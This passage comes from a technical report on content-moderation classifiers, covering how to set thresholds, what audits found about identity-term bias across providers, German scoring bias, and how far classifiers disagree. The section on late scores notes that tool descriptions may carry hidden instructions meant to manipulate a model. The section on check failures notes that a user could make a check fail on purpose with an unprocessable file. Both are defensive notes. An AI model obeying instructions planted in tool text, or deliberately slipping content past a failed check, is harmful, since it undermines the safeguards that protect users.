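| Expected cost of blocking it | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Decision | Block | Pass |

The rule leads to bad decisions if p isn't calibrated. Suppose a forum's operators consider both mistakes equally bad and so set the threshold at 0.5. If they used raw Perspective scores as p on tweets like those in the British study, they would block tweets that score 0.7, even though about four out of five of those would be acceptable.

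The harm from a mistake also varies by category. Missing a suicide threat is usually worse than missing an insult, so one threshold for all thirteen of OpenAI's scores is unlikely to be right. Missed content and wrong blocks often harm different people. A wrong block mostly harms the user who was blocked, and developers can easily underestimate that harm because many of these users leave without complaining.

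Human review is a third option. If reviewers are always right, a message is worth reviewing when the loss from a review is smaller than the expected losses from both passing and blocking the message. In the crime-fiction tool, if a review counts as a loss of 0.2 on the same scale, reviewers should see every message with a probability between 0.2 and 0.95.

Reviewers may not have time for that many messages. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public classifiers would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English. Reviewing 1% would catch 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries. A small team may therefore have to set its threshold by the number of messages it can read in a day, and accept that it will miss some harmful ones.

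### When the ranking is good and the threshold is bad

A classifier can rank messages well and still make poor decisions about which to block. Hartmann and colleagues also tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-generated sentences in which much of the hate is implicit. Perspective's area under the ROC curve, or AUC, was 82.9%, which means that a randomly chosen hateful sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one about 83% of the time. But its accuracy was only 61.6%, on a test set where random guessing would get 50%. It missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the acceptable ones.

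The threshold was too high for this kind of text. If every hateful sentence scored 0.3 and every acceptable one 0.1, the classifier would rank them perfectly, yet a threshold of 0.5 would miss all the hateful ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, but it would also have wrongly flagged more acceptable ones. Because the ranking was imperfect, no threshold could have caught every hateful sentence without flagging some acceptable text.

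A developer who sees results like these should try other thresholds before replacing the classifier. Changing the threshold only helps if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before classifying, with 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers limited its false positive rate to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, because there were almost no scores between the extremes for a threshold to separate.

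Scores that rank cases well can also be useful without calibration. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models that accept written rules and return a decision with a confidence value. In several settings, the confidence values from one model, Jev, were good enough to select decisions for human review, although they weren't consistently calibrated. The other model's confidence values were less helpful for finding errors.

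### Choosing a threshold on the application's own data

The safest way to begin is to run the classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI in hospitals, calls this shadow mode and recommends collecting at least a few hundred cases for each use. The developer records every score, then has people label a sample of the messages according to the application's policy. Ideally, at least two people label each message without seeing its score. *ClinGuard* uses clinicians who didn't write the rules as reviewers, and treats their disagreements as evidence that the rules are too vague.

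A purely random sample is inefficient. If one message in 200 breaks the rules, 1,000 random messages will contain about five violations, too few to compare thresholds. The developer can instead sample from each band of scores, as Vidgen and colleagues did, and scale the results up to the whole traffic. Here is an invented example with 100,000 messages:

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Violating in sample | Estimated violations |
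|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 95,000 | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 95 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 60 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,200 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 180 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 500 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 150 |
| 0.8 and above | 300 | 200 | 170 (85%) | 255 |

The percentages serve as calibrated probabilities, whatever the provider says about its scores. Suppose the homework helper and the crime-fiction tool both got these results. The homework helper should block any band in which more than 10% of messages are violations, so its threshold is a score of 0.4. It would block 2,000 messages, 585 of them violations, and miss 155 violations. The crime-fiction tool should block only bands in which more than 80% are violations, so its threshold is 0.8. It would block 300 messages, 255 of them violations, and miss 485 violations.

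Many researchers choose the threshold with the best F1, a single number that combines precision and recall. *FlexGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation model with scores from 0 to 100, does this by default, trying each threshold on a small labelled set. In the example above, the best F1 is at 0.6. Using that threshold instead of each application's own best one would raise the homework helper's total cost by about a fifth and nearly triple the crime-fiction tool's.

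The lowest band needs the most labels because it holds most of the traffic. If the labellers had found three violations there instead of one, the estimate for that band would have risen from 95 to 285. Measuring the false positive rate also takes a large sample. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in writing, sets a threshold for a chosen false positive rate only if the test data is expected to contain at least 25 false positives at that rate. By that standard, a developer aiming for a rate of 0.5% needs 5,000 acceptable messages.

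The developer should then measure the error rates on labelled messages that were not used to choose the threshold, since error rates tend to be lower on the messages that were. The results hold only for similar traffic and the same version of the classifier, so the developer should measure again when the application gains a new group of users or the provider updates the classifier.

### Late scores and unchecked text

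When an application streams its replies, OpenAI's attached scores arrive too late for any threshold to block a reply before the user sees it. The developer can remove a bad reply after showing it, or hold every reply back until the scores arrive, which makes the user wait. A compromise is to hold back one paragraph at a time and send each to the separate moderation endpoint. This takes more requests, and a paragraph may look harmless without the one before it. The user's own message can be checked in time with a separate call before generation.

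OpenAI's attached check doesn't score tool names, tool descriptions, or the schemas that define the format of tool calls and replies. The language model reads this text, and an outside company may have written it. A developer can send each description to the moderation endpoint when adding a tool, but the endpoint only detects content in OpenAI's thirteen categories, none of which covers hidden instructions meant to manipulate the model.

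### Blocking or passing when the check fails

When an attached check returns an error instead of scores, OpenAI's sample code in Python, JavaScript and Java stops the program, while its Ruby sample prints whatever came back. A JavaScript program that doesn't check for the error can easily let the message through, because the error object's "flagged" field is undefined and an if-statement treats undefined as false.

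Without a score, the cost rule can still help with the choice between blocking and passing. The best estimate of p is then the share of violations in ordinary traffic. If that share is 0.5%, blocking is worthwhile only when a miss is more than 199 times as bad as a wrong block. In an outage affecting 10,000 messages, an application that blocked everything would turn away 9,950 acceptable messages to stop 50 violations. By this calculation, even the homework helper, with its ratio of nine to one, should let messages through.

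It might still block them, for two good reasons. First, a wrong block does less harm during a short failure than at other times, because "Please try again in a minute" is much less annoying than a refusal that accuses a child of breaking the rules. Second, the estimate of 0.5% assumes that failures are unrelated to what users send. If someone can make the check fail on purpose, for example with a file the service can't process, violations will be far more common among the unchecked messages. An application can retry a failed check once or twice, then block the message if its check keeps failing while other users' checks succeed. In a general outage, it could keep answering ordinary questions and switch off the features where a missed violation would do the most harm.

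## What audits of moderation APIs have measured

Several research groups have tested moderation classifiers independently of the providers, on texts that other people labelled. They can't inspect the models or the training data, so they work from the texts they send and the scores they get back.

### How outsiders test a closed classifier

The simplest method is to send the classifier texts that people have already labelled and count the false positives and false negatives. The results can depend on which of the classifier's categories the auditor matches to the dataset's labels and, if the API returns only scores, on where the auditor sets the threshold.

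Auditors can test whether a group's name affects a classifier's scores by changing only that name in a sentence. In an example from the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across five services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Only the group's name differs, so it accounts for the difference of 0.06. Error rates alone can't isolate this effect. If a classifier wrongly flags more sentences about Muslims than about Christians, the word "Muslim" might be the cause, or the sentences about Muslims might be harder to judge.

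A swap test covers only the words an auditor thought of swapping. To estimate how much every word contributes to a score, auditors use Shapley values, a method from game theory. They mask words and record how the score changes as each one is revealed. Here is an invented example for the text "proud lesbian":

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| "proud" | 0.05 |
| "lesbian" | 0.45 |
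| Both | 0.35 |

Revealing "lesbian" adds 0.40 to the score if revealed first and 0.30 if revealed second, so its contribution is the average, 0.35. "Proud" adds nothing if revealed first and subtracts 0.10 if revealed second, so its contribution is −0.05. Together they account for the difference of 0.30 between the masked text and the complete one. A text of 20 words has more than a million combinations of visible and masked words, so auditors work from a sample. Even with sampling, Hartmann and colleagues needed two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and for Microsoft's service.

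Auditors can also estimate flagging thresholds that a provider hasn't published. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, sent more than 560,000 texts to OpenAI's endpoint and compared the scores with the flags. The threshold for each category had to lie between the highest score without a flag and the lowest score with one. In the version they tested, which is now an older one, the threshold was about 0.11 for threatening hate, 0.40 for hate and 0.71 for graphic violence. A developer who had used 0.5 for every category would have been more lenient than OpenAI on threatening hate and stricter on graphic violence.

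### Five services on four datasets

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to classifiers from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Jigsaw. They used four public English datasets. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain a lot of implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs or threats. Hate in the other two, Civil Comments and HateXplain, is more explicit. Civil Comments texts average 48 words, and HateXplain posts are much shorter.

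Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in per cent.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7 / 52 | 13 / 25 | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 |
| OpenAI | 6 / 33 | 9 / 53 | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 |
| Perspective | 1 / 75 | 22 / 55 | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 |
| Microsoft | 16 / 64 | 32 / 42 | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 |
| Google Cloud | 39 / 36 | 50 / 22 | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 |

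Amazon and OpenAI did best overall, but no service did well on everything. All five missed more than a fifth of the hateful texts in both ToxiGen and SBIC, and all five wrongly flagged more than 40% of the acceptable posts in HateXplain. A service's performance can vary widely between datasets. Amazon wrongly flagged 8% of acceptable texts in Civil Comments and 44% in HateXplain.

A provider's own test can overstate how well its classifier works on other data. Jigsaw reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its test data. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset, but 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

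One of the paper's ToxiGen figures for OpenAI is probably wrong. Half the sentences in the test set were hateful, so accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of the two error rates. This holds for the other four services. For OpenAI the calculation gives 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%, and the F1 score it reports is also consistent with the lower number. If the accuracy and the false positive rate are right, OpenAI missed about 54% of hateful sentences instead of 33%, which would put it third of the five on this measure instead of first. The paper also describes all four datasets as balanced, but its figures for HateXplain are consistent only if about 59% of the posts were hateful.

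### Identity words and implicit hate

For their swap test, Hartmann and colleagues paired each of 34 words for marginalised groups with a word for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from simple templates and another 9,190 from HateXplain posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of all five services. The word "gay" added an especially large 0.24 on average. Amazon's scores rose the most for words about Muslims and Jews, though only in acceptable sentences. OpenAI's classifier showed the least bias. Words for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white".

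Training data is a likely cause, and it may also explain why OpenAI's earlier classifier flagged "all immigrants." Of the HateXplain posts that contained one of the 34 words, annotators had labelled 85% as hateful.

A classifier that relies on such words will also miss hate that avoids them. One ToxiGen sentence, which claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, is plainly racist but contains no slur and names no group. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" were among those that most lowered the scores of hateful sentences.

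Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain and recorded the likely reason for each mistake. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the reasons for misses, depending on the service. These were some of the main reasons for false positives, as a percentage of all the reasons recorded for each service:

| Acceptable text | Amazon | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Microsoft | Perspective |
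|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16 | 12 | 35 | 9 | 16 |
| Slur used without hate | 16 | 13 | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Counter-speech challenges a hateful remark, often by repeating part of it, as in "Calling refugees vermin is disgusting." A reclaimed slur is one that members of a group use about themselves, as many people now do with "queer". The table shows what share of a service's mistakes involve such texts, not how often the service flags them. Still, anyone running a forum for gay teenagers or an anti-racism campaign should expect these mistakes to affect the people the forum is meant to serve.

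### Google Cloud's topic categories

Google Cloud's classifier produced the most extreme result in the audit. ToxiGen included 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half acceptable, and the classifier flagged 385. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable sentences. Results were similar for sentences about disabled people.

Part of the explanation may be that several of Google Cloud's 16 categories are ordinary topics, including "Religion & Belief", "Health", "Politics" and "Finance". A sentence about a synagogue should score highly for religion whether or not it is hateful. If an auditor or developer counts a high score in any category as a flag, the service will appear to classify almost every mention of Judaism or disability as harmful.

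Other results fit this explanation. Hartmann and colleagues were puzzled that the swap test found no large difference between Google's scores for "Muslim" and "Christian", but both words are about religion. Proebsting and colleagues found that Google's scores for template sentences rose by the same factor, 2.16, for Christian and non-Christian groups. In their tests on longer texts, acceptable content about disability triggered the "Health" category, and content about non-Christian religions triggered "Religion & Belief".

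Topic categories may not fully explain Google's high false positive rate. Hartmann and colleagues report that the rate stayed high in several configurations, even though they matched the categories to each dataset as closely as they could. A developer who uses this service should still leave the topic categories out of the blocking rule.

### Wrongly flagged text about nine groups

Proebsting and colleagues looked only at acceptable text and asked whether classifiers flag it more often when it concerns a particular group. They call their measure speech suppression:

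speech suppression for a group = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false positive rate for all texts.

Speech suppression is the share of acceptable texts about a group that a classifier flags, divided by the share it flags of all acceptable texts, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. OpenAI's classifier flagged about 20% of all acceptable comments and tweets. Its speech suppression for non-Christian religions was 2.19, which means it flagged about 44% of the acceptable texts about those religions. For services that return only scores, the researchers took each text's highest category score and divided the group's median by the overall median.

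The audit covered five systems. Three were the services from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Jigsaw. The other two were Llama Guard, Meta's model for checking chatbot conversations, and Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, which followed a moderation prompt Anthropic had published. The nine groups were men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people and disabled people.

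Four of the seven datasets contained comments, tweets and other short texts. The others were OpenAI's public test set and two new collections of film and television synopses, chosen because people increasingly use language models to write fiction. Labelling thousands of synopses by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers used age ratings instead, counting a synopsis as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or lower or the programme TV-14 or lower. This is a sensible way to measure wrongful flags, since a short summary of a film suitable for teenagers should nearly always be acceptable.

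The table shows the worst-affected group for each system.

| System | Comments and tweets | Synopses and OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flags | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| OpenAI, scores | Non-Christian, 3.26 | Women, 1.88 |
| Llama Guard, flags | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude, flags | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Google Cloud, scores | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
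| Perspective, scores | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

A large ratio can go with a fairly low error rate. OpenAI flagged only 3% of acceptable texts in the right-hand column, so its ratio of 5.05 means it flagged about 15% of those about men. Claude had a smaller ratio but flagged about 25% of them. Claude's ratio of 1.97 on comments and tweets can't be right as it stands, because the paper gives its overall false positive rate there as 60%, and 1.97 times that is more than 100%.

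The results for men are also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have been reacting to violence instead of to men. Proebsting and colleagues identified films about men partly from Wikipedia's lists of films about kings, princes and brothers, and such films may well be more violent than average. When they read 50 texts that OpenAI's classifier had wrongly flagged in this part of the data, 29 contained violence. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects.

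A regression estimated the effect of each group while holding text length, type of dataset and the other groups constant. Non-Christian religions were the only group for which every system gave worse results. Text about one of these religions had about three times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI, and more than five times the odds with Llama Guard. Content about straight people and Christians fared best, and on several systems it did better than text about no group.

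Template sentences give a cleaner comparison because only the group changes. OpenAI had added similar sentences to its training data to reduce bias, and its classifier flagged almost none of the acceptable templates for seven of the nine groups. The ratio was still 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. The training seems to have helped more with templates than with real writing, since the ratio for non-Christian religions was 0.1 on templates and 2.19 on comments and tweets.

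Wrongful flags often fell into categories that matched stereotypes. Text about disability was more likely than other text to be flagged as self-harm, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. Text about sexual orientation triggered the sexual category, whether it concerned gay or straight people. Of 50 comments and tweets that OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged, 42 mentioned politics, which is a concern for anyone using it to moderate a news site.

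### Gaps in flag rates between groups

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared OpenAI, Perspective, Google Cloud and Clarifai, which also sells classifiers. They mainly measured demographic parity, the difference between the share of comments about one group that a classifier flags and the share it flags for another group. If a classifier flags 30% of comments about women and 22% of comments about men, the gap is 8 percentage points.

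On comments from a Jigsaw dataset, OpenAI's gaps were as follows:

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heterosexual and other sexual orientations | 13.2 |
| Men and other genders | 7.4 |
| White and other ethnic groups | 5.1 |
| Physical and other disabilities | 3.3 |

The other three services also had their largest gaps for sexual orientation. Among comments that mentioned both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's gap for ethnicity doubled to 10.4 points, and its gap for gender fell to 3.5 points.

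Demographic parity is a weak test of bias because it doesn't account for whether the comments were toxic. If comments about gay people are abusive more often than comments about straight people, a perfect classifier will flag comments about gay people more often. Achara and Chhabra partly addressed this by repeating the comparison on comments that another model had classified as negative about the group, but negative comments can still vary widely in toxicity. Demographic parity also doesn't measure accuracy. A classifier that flagged comments at random would show almost no gap between groups, and the researchers used one as their standard of perfect fairness. Google Cloud came closest to that standard, but it also flagged a much larger share of comments than the other services.

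The threshold also affected fairness. When the researchers raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective's gaps became smaller and Google Cloud's became larger. A developer who changes a threshold to reduce total errors should check how the change affects each group.

### German scores on Perspective

These audits used English text, and a classifier can behave quite differently in another language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) found that Perspective gave German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages.

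The researchers first noticed this when they scored 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries in September 2022. The median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. To check whether German speakers were simply ruder, they machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions in late 2023. The median score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations.

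Italian tweets scored about the same before and after machine translation into English, so the lower English scores probably didn't come from translation softening insults. German translations of Italian tweets also scored higher than English translations. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are rarely abusive, scored higher in German too.

Most of these scores were far below any normal threshold, but the bias was greatest among the tweets with the highest German scores. At Jigsaw's recommended threshold of 0.7, a filter would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Across all thresholds tested, the median increase in removals was about 430%.

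The cause is still unclear. Umlauts made little difference, and no particular words explained the pattern. However, more than 10% of the German scores took one of just ten values, identical to eight decimal places, which suggests a fault in the model.

Developers can run the same check on any classifier by translating a few hundred of their users' acceptable messages and comparing the scores, which is especially worthwhile in languages with little published testing. Chat models have a related problem with their own refusals. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues found that 15 models gave evasive replies more often in Zulu than in German.

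### Disputed labels and artificial samples

An audit's error rates depend on the accuracy of its labels. When Hartmann and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's false positives, they judged that 10% were hateful after all and were unsure about another 13%. Of the false negatives, they thought 12% weren't hateful and were unsure about another 18%. Roughly a quarter of the classifier's apparent mistakes were therefore open to argument. Agreement between the two reviewers was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

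Some of the text is also artificial, including most of ToxiGen. The reviewers disagreed with ToxiGen's labels more often than with HateXplain's. Template sentences are even stranger and include phrases such as "hug gay" that few people would type. They can isolate the effect of one word, but they can't show how often the problem arises in real conversations.

The samples also contain a far larger share of hate than real traffic, so measured precision is higher than it would be in an application. The swap tests are less vulnerable to these problems because they compare two versions of the same sentence, and so don't depend on an annotator's label or on the share of hateful texts in the sample. If "gay" raises the score of an otherwise identical sentence by 0.24, people who define hate differently can still agree that the classifier is biased.

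### Results for versions that providers have replaced

Audits measure a classifier as it was on the day of the test, and several of the results described here no longer match what a new customer would get.

| Service | Version named in the audits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | text-moderation-001 and text-moderation-007 | OpenAI introduced its current classifier in September 2024 |
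| Perspective | v1alpha1 | Closes after December 31, 2026 |
| Microsoft | Azure Content Moderator v1.0 | Microsoft now sells a different service, Content Safety |
| Google Cloud | v2, with a model dated August 2023 | Still on sale |
| Amazon Comprehend | 2017-11-27 | Still on sale, with no model date given in the audit |

Hartmann and colleagues finished their tests on August 18, 2024, about five weeks before OpenAI released its current classifier. They list the version they tested as text-moderation-001, while Achara and Chhabra name text-moderation-007. Proebsting and colleagues worked with 11 OpenAI categories and no "illicit" ones, so they presumably tested an older version too. None of these three papers' OpenAI results should be quoted as measurements of the current endpoint. The new classifier may or may not have the same bias around sexual orientation, but OpenAI's information sheet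 still lists bias around identity terms as a weakness.

It is hard to know whether the results apply to the services that are still on sale. Amazon's "2017-11-27" identifies the version of the API, which can stay the same while the company replaces the model behind it. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but those tests only cover the spring and early summer of 2024. Llama Guard is easier to check because Meta lets people download it, so anyone who has kept the version from the audit can run it again.

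Repeating a small part of an audit takes much less work than doing the original. Proebsting and colleagues have published their code and data. A developer could take 100 acceptable messages that mention a group, swap the group's name in each, and send both versions to the current classifier in a few minutes. A developer who saves the messages and scores can rerun the test whenever the provider announces an update.

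## How far classifiers disagree on the same text

Audits depend on labels that people often dispute. Researchers can avoid that problem by sending the same text to several classifiers and comparing the results. The comparison shows how much a user's treatment depends on the developer's choice of provider, though it can't show which classifier is right.

### Cohen's kappa

Because most text is acceptable, two classifiers can agree on most messages and still flag different ones. For example, if each flags 10 out of 100 messages and only 3 are flagged by both, they agree on 86 messages but disagree on 14 of the 17 that at least one of them flagged.

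| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| A passes | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 86 messages. But if each had flagged 10% of messages at random, they would still agree on about 82, because both would flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

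A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". In the example, both classifiers flag only 3 of the 17 messages that at least one of them flags, so the kappa of 0.22 is a better guide to how far they agree than the 86% agreement rate.

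Real data can be even more lopsided. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a study of product recommendations by AI models, compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but kappa was 0.29 because about 96% of each company's failures were at the same early stage, so chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it falls when two classifiers have different thresholds. Suppose A and B rank every message identically, but A flags the top 5% and B flags the top 20%. They agree on 85% of messages, chance agreement is 77%, and kappa is only 0.35. A developer could remove all the disagreement by changing one threshold.

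### Seven systems and 125 groups

For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) sent about 1.34 million artificial sentences to seven systems. Three were OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Mistral AI's moderation endpoint and the Perspective API. The other four were general-purpose chat models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), which they asked to rate each sentence for hate speech. The OpenAI classifier they tested is still the current one, but Mistral AI has since replaced its own.

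Most of the sentences were hostile. Each began with "All" or "Some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 insults or accusations. Nearly all went on to incite action against the group, from "and we can't let them continue unchecked" to "and they need to be exterminated". The groups ranged from Muslims and blind people to Ivy League students and anti-vaxxers, and some of the names were slurs. Every group appeared with every phrase, so the experiment was a very large swap test.

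On the hostile sentences, Mistral AI's endpoint had the highest average score, 0.943, and Perspective the lowest, 0.514. The systems differed even more in how widely their scores were spread. The middle half of Mistral AI's scores fell within a range of 0.014, and the middle half of OpenAI's within a range of 0.747.

A wide spread in a classifier's scores, which Fasching and Lelkes treat as a sign of inconsistency, could equally mean that the classifier is telling sentences apart. Their sentences include both "All college students are too sensitive" and calls to exterminate ethnic groups. These should get very different scores, so a classifier that scores nearly everything the same may not be distinguishing between them at all.

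These are the average scores of six of the systems for hostile sentences about two of the groups:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint has the lowest score for "woke people" and the second highest for Christians, although the insults are the same. Its definition of hate covers religion but not political views, which probably explains most of the difference. Mistral AI's endpoint scores the two groups almost the same. The two services would therefore protect a political forum's users quite differently.

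### What the raw scores can't show

The scores in that table have no common scale, so they don't show that Mistral AI's endpoint is more than twice as strict as OpenAI's about "woke people". The researchers told the chat models that 1 meant no hate speech, 5 moderate hate speech and 10 extreme hate speech, so a middling score from GPT-4o means that it rated the sentence moderately hateful. The endpoints return confidence rather than severity, so a middling score from OpenAI's endpoint means uncertainty about whether the sentence is hateful.

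The thresholds differ too. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral AI's endpoint flags text scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags text scoring above about 0.40. Perspective returns no flags, but *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested moderation tools on comments from German newspapers, gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the recommended threshold for research.

Even when the thresholds are known, a classifier's decisions are hard to infer from its average score. Mistral AI's endpoint averaged 0.943 on sentences about "woke people", so it must have flagged at least 85% of them. OpenAI's average of 0.417 could result from flagging anywhere from 3% of the sentences to all of them, so the two services might have agreed on almost every sentence or almost none.

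Fasching and Lelkes collected yes-or-no verdicts from every system except Perspective, but they don't report how often any two systems gave the same verdict. In a preliminary test of the four chat models, they tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences. Each model's answers hardly changed with the wording of the prompt. They found "substantial disagreement" between the models but don't quantify it.

### Praise for the Ku Klux Klan

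The results on friendly sentences are much more informative because some scores are so extreme that the choice of threshold hardly matters. The researchers wrote positive sentences such as "All [group] are great people" and neutral ones such as "Some [group] are okay". On positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Mistral AI's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Perspective averaged 0.596 on compliments about "stupid people".

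Mistral AI's endpoint gave sentences praising Ku Klux Klan members scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's scores averaged 0.03. Given these scores, OpenAI's endpoint could have flagged at most 7.5% of the sentences and Mistral AI's must have flagged nearly all of them, so the two disagreed on at least about 90% of the sentences.

The paper counts Mistral AI's high scores here as false positives, but many forums would want to block a post calling Klan members great people. People who consider praise for a violent racist organisation hateful will prefer Mistral AI's result, while those who want a classifier to judge only what a sentence says about its target will prefer OpenAI's.

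Slurs in friendly sentences caused a similar split. Claude scored positive sentences containing slurs for Black people between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested slurs in more natural text, using 300 real and crafted posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the majority judgment, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use, though its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. Chance and Chang conclude that how a reclaimed post is treated depends less on any stated policy than on which vendor the platform uses.

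### Comparing yes-or-no decisions

Earlier research had found wide disagreement between classifiers' flags. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues ran nine openly available classifiers on three million YouTube comments about videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They borrowed the noise audit from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, who measured how much judges or insurance assessors differ on the same case without deciding who was right.

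Agreement among all nine classifiers, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.27 on comments from CNN's channel, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. Nearly half the comments got no flags, and about 17.5% were flagged by exactly one classifier. All nine flagged only 0.03%, or roughly 900 comments. The classifiers disagree less than that last figure suggests, because a single very lenient classifier is enough to make unanimous flags rare.

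These were small models from before the current generation, and none was a provider's hosted service. But eight of the nine had the same architecture, and the researchers trained each on a different public dataset, so most of the disagreement among those eight presumably came from the datasets and the people who labelled them.

Newer models agree more, but sometimes only slightly. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guard models, which are language models that developers can download and run as moderation classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. On about 308,000 sentences from the web, kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

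The researchers point to the categories, not model size, to explain the difference, since all three models are about the same size. On sentences that simpler filters had passed, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy. Three quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and harmful representation of groups, while Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime and political sensitivity. A sentence explaining how to disable antivirus software before installing pirated programs might break one model's rules and not another's. Much of the low kappa therefore reflects different policies, and a developer who turned off the irrelevant categories would probably see better agreement.

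Classifiers that flag similar shares of text can still disagree about which texts to flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that look up documents before answering, had three guard models judge the same replies. Llama Guard flagged 14%, Google's ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard but 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. These figures imply that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both flagged about 9% of replies, and that only one of the two flagged about another 14%.

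Published error rates show the minimum level of disagreement between hosted services. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google Cloud flagged 39% of the acceptable ToxiGen sentences and Perspective flagged 1%, so they disagreed on at least 38% of those sentences.

### How often people disagree

Classifiers look less erratic when compared with human moderators, who also disagree with one another. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, made over five years in 24 Reddit communities. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it, and 13.54% of the decisions belonged to disputed cases. Trolling, hate speech and harassment made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Spam and formatting rules caused few disputes.

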